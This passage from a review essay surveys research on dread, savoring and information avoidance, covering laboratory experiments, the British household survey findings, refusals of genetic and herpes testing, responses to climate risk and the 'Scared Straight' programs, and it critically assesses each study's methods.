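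Impatience may not be the whole explanation. Hardisty and Weber found in an earlier working paper, *Kisses vs. Shocks*, that thinking about future bad events affects people more than thinking about good ones, even after allowing for loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to hurt more than an equal gain pleases. Dawson and Johnson call this extra strength of dread "dread aversion".

Comparing past and future events can help test the role of waiting, because nobody has to wait for something that has already happened. *The Sign Effect in Past and Future Discounting* (Molouki, Hardisty and Caruso, 2019) reports six studies, with 1,077 participants, that compared how people felt when anticipating and remembering events. People discounted gains more than losses, but the difference was larger for future events than for past ones, and it was related to how they felt when thinking about the events.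 Impatience would produce this result, but anticipation and memory also differ in other ways.

In *Waiting for Merlot*, Kumar, Killingsworth and Gilovich (2014) present evidence that savoring is real. They asked 97 students to think of something they planned to buy soon and rate how pleasant it was to look forward to it, from −4 to 4. Ratings averaged 2.64 for experiences such as concerts and 1.37 for possessions such as laptops. The difference matches Loewenstein's prediction that people savor brief pleasures more than lasting ones, though Kumar and colleagues suggest other reasons for it, such as the social side of experiences.

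The effect on mood was much smaller. In another study, the same researchers used a phone app to ask 2,266 adults at random moments how happy they were, from 0 to 100, and whether they were thinking about a future purchase. Those thinking about an experience were 2.4 points happier than those not thinking about a purchase. Happier people may plan more experiences, so the researchers also compared each person's answers at different moments. In that comparison, the difference was only 1.2 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Thinking about a possession made no detectable difference.

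Waiting in line was barely pleasant, even when people were waiting for an experience. Kumar and colleagues asked another 97 students to recall waiting in a long line. On the same scale from −4 to 4, those who had waited for an experience rated the wait 0.28 on average, while those who had waited for a possession rated it −0.66. Ratings this close to zero are consistent with savoring and impatience largely canceling out.

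A lottery experiment in *Fantasy and Dread* (Ganguly and Tasoff, 2016) also suggests that other motives often outweigh savoring. Ganguly and Tasoff gave 194 people, mostly students, envelopes that might contain a prize. Participants could give up 50 cents to open an envelope early or to keep it closed until later.

| Possible prize | Paid to open it early | Paid to keep it closed |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 18% | 36% |
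| $100 | 43% | 25% |

A larger prize made people keener to find out the result. It should have made them keener to wait if they mainly wanted to enjoy the hope of winning. Curiosity may explain this just as well as impatience does, since a larger prize gives people more reason to wonder about the result.

### Dread or the wish to be done

A preference for early pain does not prove that dread caused it. Some researchers set this question aside. *Social discounting of pain*, for example, uses "dread" only as a label for choosing the sooner pain. To test whether the feeling causes the choice, an experimenter has to change the feeling and see whether the choice changes too.

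In *Waiting is painful*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment with 138 students in China, of whom 126 passed a reading check. The students imagined having a wisdom tooth pulled without anesthetic in five days. They then copied out two passages, one about lying awake in fear and one about enjoying the days that remained. The half who copied the fearful passage first expected a more unpleasant wait than the other half did (7.5 against 6.7 on a nine-point scale).

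All the students then said whether they would rather experience each of five other bad events now or in a week. Those who had copied the fearful passage first were more inclined to choose "now" for losing 100 yuan, looking foolish in front of classmates and doing badly in a competition. The differences for a hornet sting and expulsion from a club were not significant.

This is some of the most direct evidence that dread affects choices, but it is weak. With five comparisons, a common correction for multiple tests would leave only the 100 yuan result significant. Oddly, the sting, the only physical pain among the five, showed no clear effect after a passage about physical pain. The more hopeful passage included the thought that the pain would be better a day later, so it may have suggested an answer as well as reducing dread. Such demand effects, in which participants respond to what the experimenter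 seems to want, are a particular risk when the choices are imaginary.

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues asked 232 students when in the coming year they would want to suffer one of four pains, and why.

| Imagined pain | Average pain rating (1 to 7) | Wanted it immediately | Share of reasons that mentioned dread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 3.0 | 54% | 55% |
| Hornet sting | 3.8 | 36% | 47% |
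| Scald from boiling water | 4.5 | 41% | 40% |
| Tooth extraction | 5.1 | 27% | 38% |

The students were less eager to get worse pains over with, which Loewenstein's model does not predict. In the model, doubling a pain also doubles the dread of it, so severity alone should not change the best date. If worse pains are also more vivid, people should be more eager to get them over with. When the pain was worse, the students more often mentioned needing time to prepare, or the chance that it might never come. Losses of money showed the same pattern. In another group, 46 percent wanted to lose 10 yuan immediately, but only 11 percent wanted to lose 10,000 immediately. Many of those facing the larger loss said they did not have the money yet.

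People may want to finish minor unpleasant things early just to have them done. Roberts, Imas and Fishbach (2023), in *Can't wait to pay*, call this a desire for goal closure. In seven studies with 1,871 participants, they found that people were more willing to pay extra or do extra work sooner when this completed a goal. For example, participants were more willing to pay a larger amount now instead of a smaller amount later if the payment was for the last of several services rather than the first. Dread probably doesn't explain this difference, since people should not dread the last bill more than the first. The effect also applied to gains, with people accepting less money to complete a transaction sooner.

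The desire to be done can make people accept more pain. Roberts and Fishbach (2020), in *When wanting closure reduces patients' patience*, found that people were more likely to prefer a more painful treatment if it let them finish earlier, even though it would not bring relief any sooner.

Closure and dread are difficult to separate because an unfinished task and a coming pain can both occupy the mind. Sun and colleagues counted "otherwise it is always on my mind" as a sign of dread, but it describes the desire for closure equally well. Closure is a weaker explanation for the shock experiment by Story and colleagues. Every trial ended with at least a mild burst of shocks, and participants knew their choices would not reduce the number of bursts, so taking a severe burst early ended only the wait for that burst.

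A newer explanation concerns the order in which people think of reasons. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Processing Mechanism of Negative Discounting Behavior*, link the preference for early losses to thinking first, and more often, about the advantages of an immediate loss. This explanation is compatible with dread, since someone who dreads a wait may think of its drawbacks first. But it means an experiment can change people's choices by changing what comes to mind, without necessarily changing how they feel.

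### Turning down useful news

In Averill and Rosenn's 1972 experiment, 23 percent of people chose to listen to music rather than for a warning signal that would have let them avoid an electric shock. Because the signal was useful, their choice is stronger evidence of information avoidance than a refusal of news they could not use. But listening for a signal is also tedious, and some may have thought the shock too mild to be worth the effort.

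Ganguly and Tasoff also studied a more lasting kind of news. They offered the people in their lottery experiment free tests for two types of herpes, HSV-1 and HSV-2. Avoiding a test cost $10, and 93 percent considered HSV-2 the worse of the two. According to Connecticut Public (2014), the researchers drew blood even from students who declined and then poured the sample down the sink in front of them, so fear of needles was not a reason to refuse.

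The main result in *Fantasy and Dread* is that people were three times as likely to avoid the HSV-2 test (about 15 percent) as the HSV-1 test (about 5 percent). These figures cover only the 96 people who made their testing decisions before the lottery. Among all 194 people, 11.9 percent avoided the HSV-2 test and 6.7 percent avoided the HSV-1 test. Together, the figures imply that those who did the lottery first avoided both tests about equally often, at roughly 8 percent each. Ganguly and Tasoff had a reason to focus on the people who decided about testing first, since earlier lottery choices could not have affected their decisions, but the threefold difference is based on about 20 refusals.

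Of the participants who said they would rather not know whether they had herpes, 64 percent mentioned stress or anxiety, and a third worried that other people would find out. Yet 15 of the 25 people who gave up money to avoid a test said they would like to know. They may have been avoiding this test rather than the news, because they wanted to find out somewhere else or at another time.

More fear did not always mean more avoidance, either. In a separate experiment, Ganguly and Tasoff asked people when they would want to be tested for two invented diseases. Participants rated their fear of one disease at 6.1 out of 7 and of the other at 4.4, but they avoided the two tests at similar rates, 15 percent for the more feared disease and 16 percent for the other. In the herpes experiment, too, more participants wanted news than avoided it, as about a quarter gave up $10 to get each test. The anxiety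 function must therefore differ between people, since one that makes everyone avoid bad news would not fit these data.

### Seeing a safer pattern

People can also reduce dread by misreading evidence. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, tested this in five experiments with 1,714 participants. In each round, participants could earn money by identifying which of two types of pattern appeared on a screen. One type brought a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within eight seconds or, in later experiments, of losing money. The other was safe. Participants' answers had no effect on the shock or the loss, so they did best by being as accurate as possible.

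Participants identified dangerous patterns less accurately than safe ones. Someone who correctly identified 80 percent of the safe patterns and 70 percent of the dangerous ones would have a wishful-thinking score of 10. The researchers changed which type was dangerous from round to round, so the result was not due to one type being harder to recognize. Carelessness caused by fear probably doesn't explain it either, because every round involved a threat and carelessness should have reduced accuracy on the safe patterns too. Demand effects are also less likely than in the studies of imaginary choices, because wrong answers cost participants money.

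Wishful thinking was stronger when the patterns were harder to tell apart. Increasing the reward for accuracy by as much as 200 times did not reduce it in the first three experiments. In the fourth, participants could look at the pattern for as long as they liked, and higher rewards did reduce wishful thinking among those who made more effort. This suggests that people cannot see accurately just by deciding to, but can correct themselves if more evidence is available.

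The link to dread is less certain. People who reported more anxiety also showed more wishful thinking. But when Engelmann and colleagues raised the amount participants could lose, reported anxiety rose and wishful thinking did not change detectably. If people misread the patterns to relieve dread, more dread should have led to more misreading. The increase in anxiety may have been too small to matter, or the bias may be a fixed reaction to any threat.

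The fifth experiment, with 600 participants, compared losses with gains. Participants again showed wishful thinking when the researchers described the money as a possible loss, but they were slightly pessimistic when it was described as a possible gain. People who wanted to savor a gain should have been too optimistic. The participants may instead have been protecting themselves from disappointment, like the employee in Kőszegi's example who asks about her bonus before payday.

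## Surveys, medical testing and responses to distant risks

Household surveys can capture real worries that last for months, which the laboratory experiments could not, but researchers cannot control what people worry about.

### Is dread six times as strong as savoring?

Dawson and Johnson analyzed 17 annual rounds of the British Household Panel Survey, in which 13,969 people took part an average of about nine times each. In each round, people said whether they expected to be financially better off, worse off or about the same a year later. They also said how their finances had changed over the past year and answered 12 questions about their mental state, which gave a well-being score from 0 to 36.

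Dawson and Johnson then compared each person's scores across years, so that lasting differences between cheerful and gloomy people would not affect the result. The table shows how many points well-being rose or fell relative to years in which the person reported no change.

| Change in finances | Worse off | Better off | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected over the next year | −0.582 | +0.094 | 6.2 |
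| Experienced over the past year | −1.063 | +0.519 | 2.05 |

In the second row, losses lowered well-being about twice as much as gains raised it, which is ordinary loss aversion. Expected losses had six times the effect of expected gains. If people dreaded and savored outcomes in proportion to how those outcomes would feel, this ratio should also be about two. Dawson and Johnson attribute the extra factor of about three to dread aversion.

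The University of Bath, where Dawson works, announced that dread was "more than six times stronger" than the pleasure of anticipating equivalent gains. That figure is very imprecise because the savoring effect is so small. The 95 percent confidence interval for savoring runs from 0.026 to 0.163, and dividing the dread effect of 0.582 by those values gives ratios of about 22 and 4. Still, chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two rows. Even at the least favorable end of all four confidence intervals, the ratio is 3.0 for expected changes and 2.5 for experienced ones.

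A bigger problem is that nobody asked people how much better or worse off they expected to be, so the expected gains and losses may have differed in size. One person may have expected to lose a job while another expected a small raise. Dawson and Johnson adjusted for people's social and economic circumstances in the following year, which should reduce this problem but cannot remove it.

The well-being score also mainly measures distress, with questions about things like losing sleep over worry, so it may miss the pleasure of looking forward to a raise. It did reflect the benefit of past gains, but money already received may relieve distress in a way that expected money does not. Causation may also run the other way, since someone having a bad year for other reasons may become pessimistic about money, which would look like dread in the survey data.

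Even if the ratio of six is right, dread aversion may not explain the extra factor of three. Dawson and Johnson cite evidence that people overestimate how much losses will hurt compared with gains. If people dread these exaggerated losses, the extra factor may come from their mistaken forecasts rather than from dread being a much stronger emotion than savoring.

### Risk-taking and patience

Dread aversion should make people avoid risks and want any unavoidable ones over quickly. Dawson and Johnson give the example of a coin toss to win or lose $100 that is three periods away, say three weeks. Suppose each week of anticipation is worth 5 percent of the outcome, dread is twice as strong as savoring, and there is no loss aversion. The expected savoring is worth $7.50 and the expected dread is worth −$15, so an otherwise fair bet is worth −$7.50. Someone who had to bet would accept an immediate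 toss instead, even if a win paid only $85. Dread aversion makes the bet unattractive only if there is a wait, whereas loss aversion would do so even if the toss were immediate.

The survey results fit these predictions, but the associations are weak. In 2008, 6,839 people rated their willingness to take risks from 1 to 10. The predicted rating was 5.11 for people whose dread exceeded their savoring by two standard deviations more than average, and 5.63 for people two standard deviations below average. In 2013, 4,173 people answered questions about patience, such as whether they could stick to a healthy diet. Across the same range of emotions, the people more prone to dread scored about 4 points lower on a patience scale from 0 to 100. Differences in anticipatory emotions account for only about 1 percent of the variation in either measure.

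The true links may be stronger, since nine interviews give only a rough estimate of each person's emotions. After adjustments for loss aversion, optimism, anxiety and social circumstances, the gap in risk-taking is about 0.3 points, or 0.8 if half the variation in the emotion estimates is error.

Personality may explain part of the links. After Dawson and Johnson adjusted for neuroticism and four other traits, the link with patience weakened but remained statistically significant. The link with risk-taking lost significance in three of the four versions of the analysis, including the one with the most controls. The university's announcement that the effects of dread survived this adjustment is therefore too strong. But neurotic people worry more, so adjusting for neuroticism may also remove some of the dread Dawson and Johnson wanted to measure.

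The survey also supports the idea that some people imagine the future more vividly than others, whether it is good or bad. Those who felt more dread also tended to feel more savoring.

### Refusing genetic tests

Dawson suggests that people may avoid medical screening if the results take a long time to arrive. The survey did not test this, but other researchers have studied people deciding whether to take genetic tests, whose results they may have to live with for decades.

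Mutations in the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. In 1998, Lerman and colleagues reported that 169 of 396 people from affected families declined to learn whether they carried a mutation. The information is useful because carriers can have more frequent screening or preventive surgery.

Studies conflict on whether more anxious people refuse more often, as one might expect if dread caused these refusals. CancerNetwork's *Women Who Seek BRCA1 Testing May Be More Distressed and Psychologically Vulnerable* describes a study of 149 people by Marc Schwartz in which 42 percent declined their results. The women with the most stress symptoms were the most likely to ask for them. *Factors associated with psychological distress during genetic counseling in high-risk women* reports that, among 105 breast cancer patients in Turkey, those who refused testing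 had higher depression and anxiety scores. The Turkish patients already had cancer, so their decision was different.

Caplin and Leahy's theory allows for both results, since a test can relieve anxiety or add to it depending on the shape of the anxiety function. But that flexibility makes the theory hard to check against data on who refuses testing.

People have other reasons to decline testing. In *Communication processes about predictive genetic testing within high-risk breast cancer families*, 79 carriers reported telling all their at-risk relatives about the mutation, but said that only 46 percent of those relatives took a test. Focus group participants mentioned anxiety, but also doubts about the benefits of testing and uncertainty about their own risk, particularly among men.

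Declining to learn a genetic test result does not necessarily bring relief. Lerman and colleagues found that, among people who had reported high stress beforehand, the depression rate rose from 26 to 47 percent within a month for those who declined their results. The rate fell among those who learned that they did not carry a mutation and did not change among those who learned that they did. The people who declined may have been more likely to become depressed anyway, so this does not prove that declining harmed them.

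Distress after a bad result also tends to fade. *Assessing Psychological Morbidity in Cancer-Unaffected BRCA1/2 Pathogenic Variant Carriers*, a review, found that worry and anxiety usually rose after carriers got their results but returned to their earlier level after about a year. People who refuse a test because they expect years of dread may therefore overestimate how long it would last. But the people who refuse may be those who would cope worst with bad news, and studies of carriers would then miss them.

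### Huntington's disease and chosen beliefs

Huntington's disease is a fatal brain disease that each child of an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of inheriting. A genetic test can predict it perfectly at little cost, yet fewer than 10 percent of people at risk take the test before they have symptoms. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey studied this reluctance in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013). The group they studied consisted of about 1,000 Americans, according to CNN (2016).

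People who had not taken the test considered their risk much lower than it was. They made decisions about children, savings and retirement as if they did not have the disease, and these decisions were quite different from those of people who knew they had it.

Oster and colleagues explain this with a model by Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker in which people partly choose what to believe. Optimism reduces dread but leads to worse plans. Suppose that certainty of illness causes 100 units of dread, that dread is proportional to the believed risk, and that a sick person who has planned for a healthy life loses 60 units. Someone with a 50 percent risk who skips the test and believes they are healthy feels no dread and has an expected planning loss of 30. If they take the test, they can plan correctly but can no longer ignore bad news, so their expected dread is 50 and they are worse off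 than if they had skipped it. If their beliefs had to be accurate, their expected dread would be 50 with or without the test, so dread would give them no reason to refuse it.

Oster and colleagues also found that people at higher risk were more likely to take the test. Accurate beliefs could explain this, because under the squared anxiety function discussed earlier, a test adds 25 units of expected anxiety when the risk is 50 percent but only 9 when it is 90 percent. But accurate beliefs can't explain why people at high risk plan as if they were healthy.

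But some of this optimism may not be a choice. Huntington's disease can make people less aware of their own symptoms (*Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*), so some may not have noticed early signs. People may also have refused the test because they feared that an insurer would find out, or because doctors could not prevent the disease at the time. These are good reasons not to take the test, but they don't explain the optimistic plans.

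### When fear leads to action

Fear of an illness can make people change their habits and avoid the doctor at the same time. In a 1966 experiment, Leventhal and Watts showed visitors to a state fair one of three increasingly frightening films about smoking and lung cancer. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) reports that greater fear made people less willing to have an X-ray but also led them to smoke less. Dread could explain both responses, since smoking less reduces the danger, while an X-ray may bring bad news.

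People will also pay extra to eliminate a worry. When Viscusi and Magat asked people about the risk of poisoning from an insect spray, respondents said they would pay considerably more to cut the risk from 5 in 10,000 to zero than from 15 in 10,000 to 5, although the second change would prevent twice as many poisonings. Loewenstein and colleagues attribute this to worry that starts as soon as harm is possible and grows little as the harm becomes more likely.

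But relief from worry can also make people stop acting too soon. The psychologist Elke Weber calls this the single action bias. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, describes farmers who were worried about global warming in the early 1990s. They changed how they farmed, changed how they priced their crops or lobbied the government, but hardly ever did more than one. In a later study, farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate their fields or buy crop insurance. Weber suggests that the first step relieves the worry that would have motivated the next. Farmers with plenty of stored grain may also need insurance less, so the pattern is not clear evidence that emotion is the cause.

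### Vivid dangers and slow ones

Loewenstein and colleagues argue that people's feelings about a risk often differ from their assessment of it, and that when the two conflict, feelings often determine what they do. One reason they differ is vividness. In an experiment they cite, people would pay more for flight insurance that covered death from terrorism than for insurance that covered death from any cause, including terrorism. Yet insurers struggle to sell flood insurance even when the government subsidizes it heavily. People are more likely to buy it if they have been in a flood or know someone who has, even after allowing for how likely they think another flood is. This suggests that experience makes people worry more as well as teaching them about the risk.

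Fear also tends to arise shortly before the event. In an experiment by Ned Welch, students could earn $1 by telling a joke in front of their class a week later. Nine agreed, but six of them backed out when the time came, while none of the 49 who had refused changed their minds. The study was small and the embarrassment minor, but the result fits Loewenstein's assumption that dread is weaker when the event is further away.

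Even if dread fades slowly with delay, a harm decades away causes little of it. At 0.14 per year, the rate that fits the students' answers about the electric shock, dread of a harm thirty years away is less than 2 percent as strong as it will be just before the harm occurs. People may not feel much dread about a slow danger such as climate change until it is too late to prevent the damage.

Weber uses similar reasoning to explain why climate change frightened so few people in 2006. The danger was distant and abstract, and most people knew it only from statistics. Weber describes two experiments in which people chose between a certain $9 and a 90 percent chance of $10. Of those who saw the odds on a chart, 72 percent chose the certain $9, compared with only 24 percent of those who learned the odds by drawing cards. Weber attributes the difference to people giving the most weight to recent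 experience, which usually doesn't include a rare bad outcome. For the same reason, people may worry too little about floods in most years and too much just after one.

Weber's account assumed that few people had noticed any effects of climate change, and this soon became less true. Dialogue Earth describes a study by Karen Akerlof, published before Hurricane Sandy in 2012, which found that people already believed they were experiencing global warming. That doesn't mean they were frightened, or that fear would have made them act. Cutting emissions costs money now, and one household's cuts have almost no effect on the climate, so even a frightened person cannot end the worry by acting alone.

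Greater worry about the climate may also reduce worry about other risks. In a decision exercise, an unfavorable seasonal forecast made Argentine farmers worry more about the weather and less about politics, although the political situation was the same. Weber calls this a finite pool of worry, and advises anyone raising alarm about the climate to consider which other concerns people may neglect as a result.

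### Making distant harm vivid

If distant harm is too abstract to frighten people, one remedy is to make it more vivid. Weber suggested simulating the effects of climate change on places that people know and value, but became more skeptical of appeals to fear. In *What shapes perceptions of climate change?*, Weber (2010) warns that trying to scare people may backfire and considers appeals to moral or social responsibility more promising.

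Loewenstein's 1987 paper gave "Scared Straight" as an example of making a distant harm vivid. Such programs take young offenders, or children at risk of offending, to visit prisons in the hope that what they see will deter them from crime. Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Buehler (2013), in *"Scared Straight" and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs*, reviewed nine American experiments with 946 participants.

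In an updated review, *'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*, Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2022) conclude that these programs increase delinquency compared with doing nothing. In an analysis that left out two trials with weaker methods, the programs multiplied the odds of offending by 1.68. If 30 out of 100 young people would have offended without a visit, about 42 would offend after one. The confidence interval is wide, from 32 to 53, but even the lowest figure is an increase.

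MMU PERU's *Scared Straight programmes* notes that the most recent of these trials dates from 1983 and that nobody knows why the visits increased crime. The visits may not have frightened the participants, or may have frightened them without making prison seem a likely result of their own behavior. Some participants may also have committed crimes to show their friends that they were not afraid.
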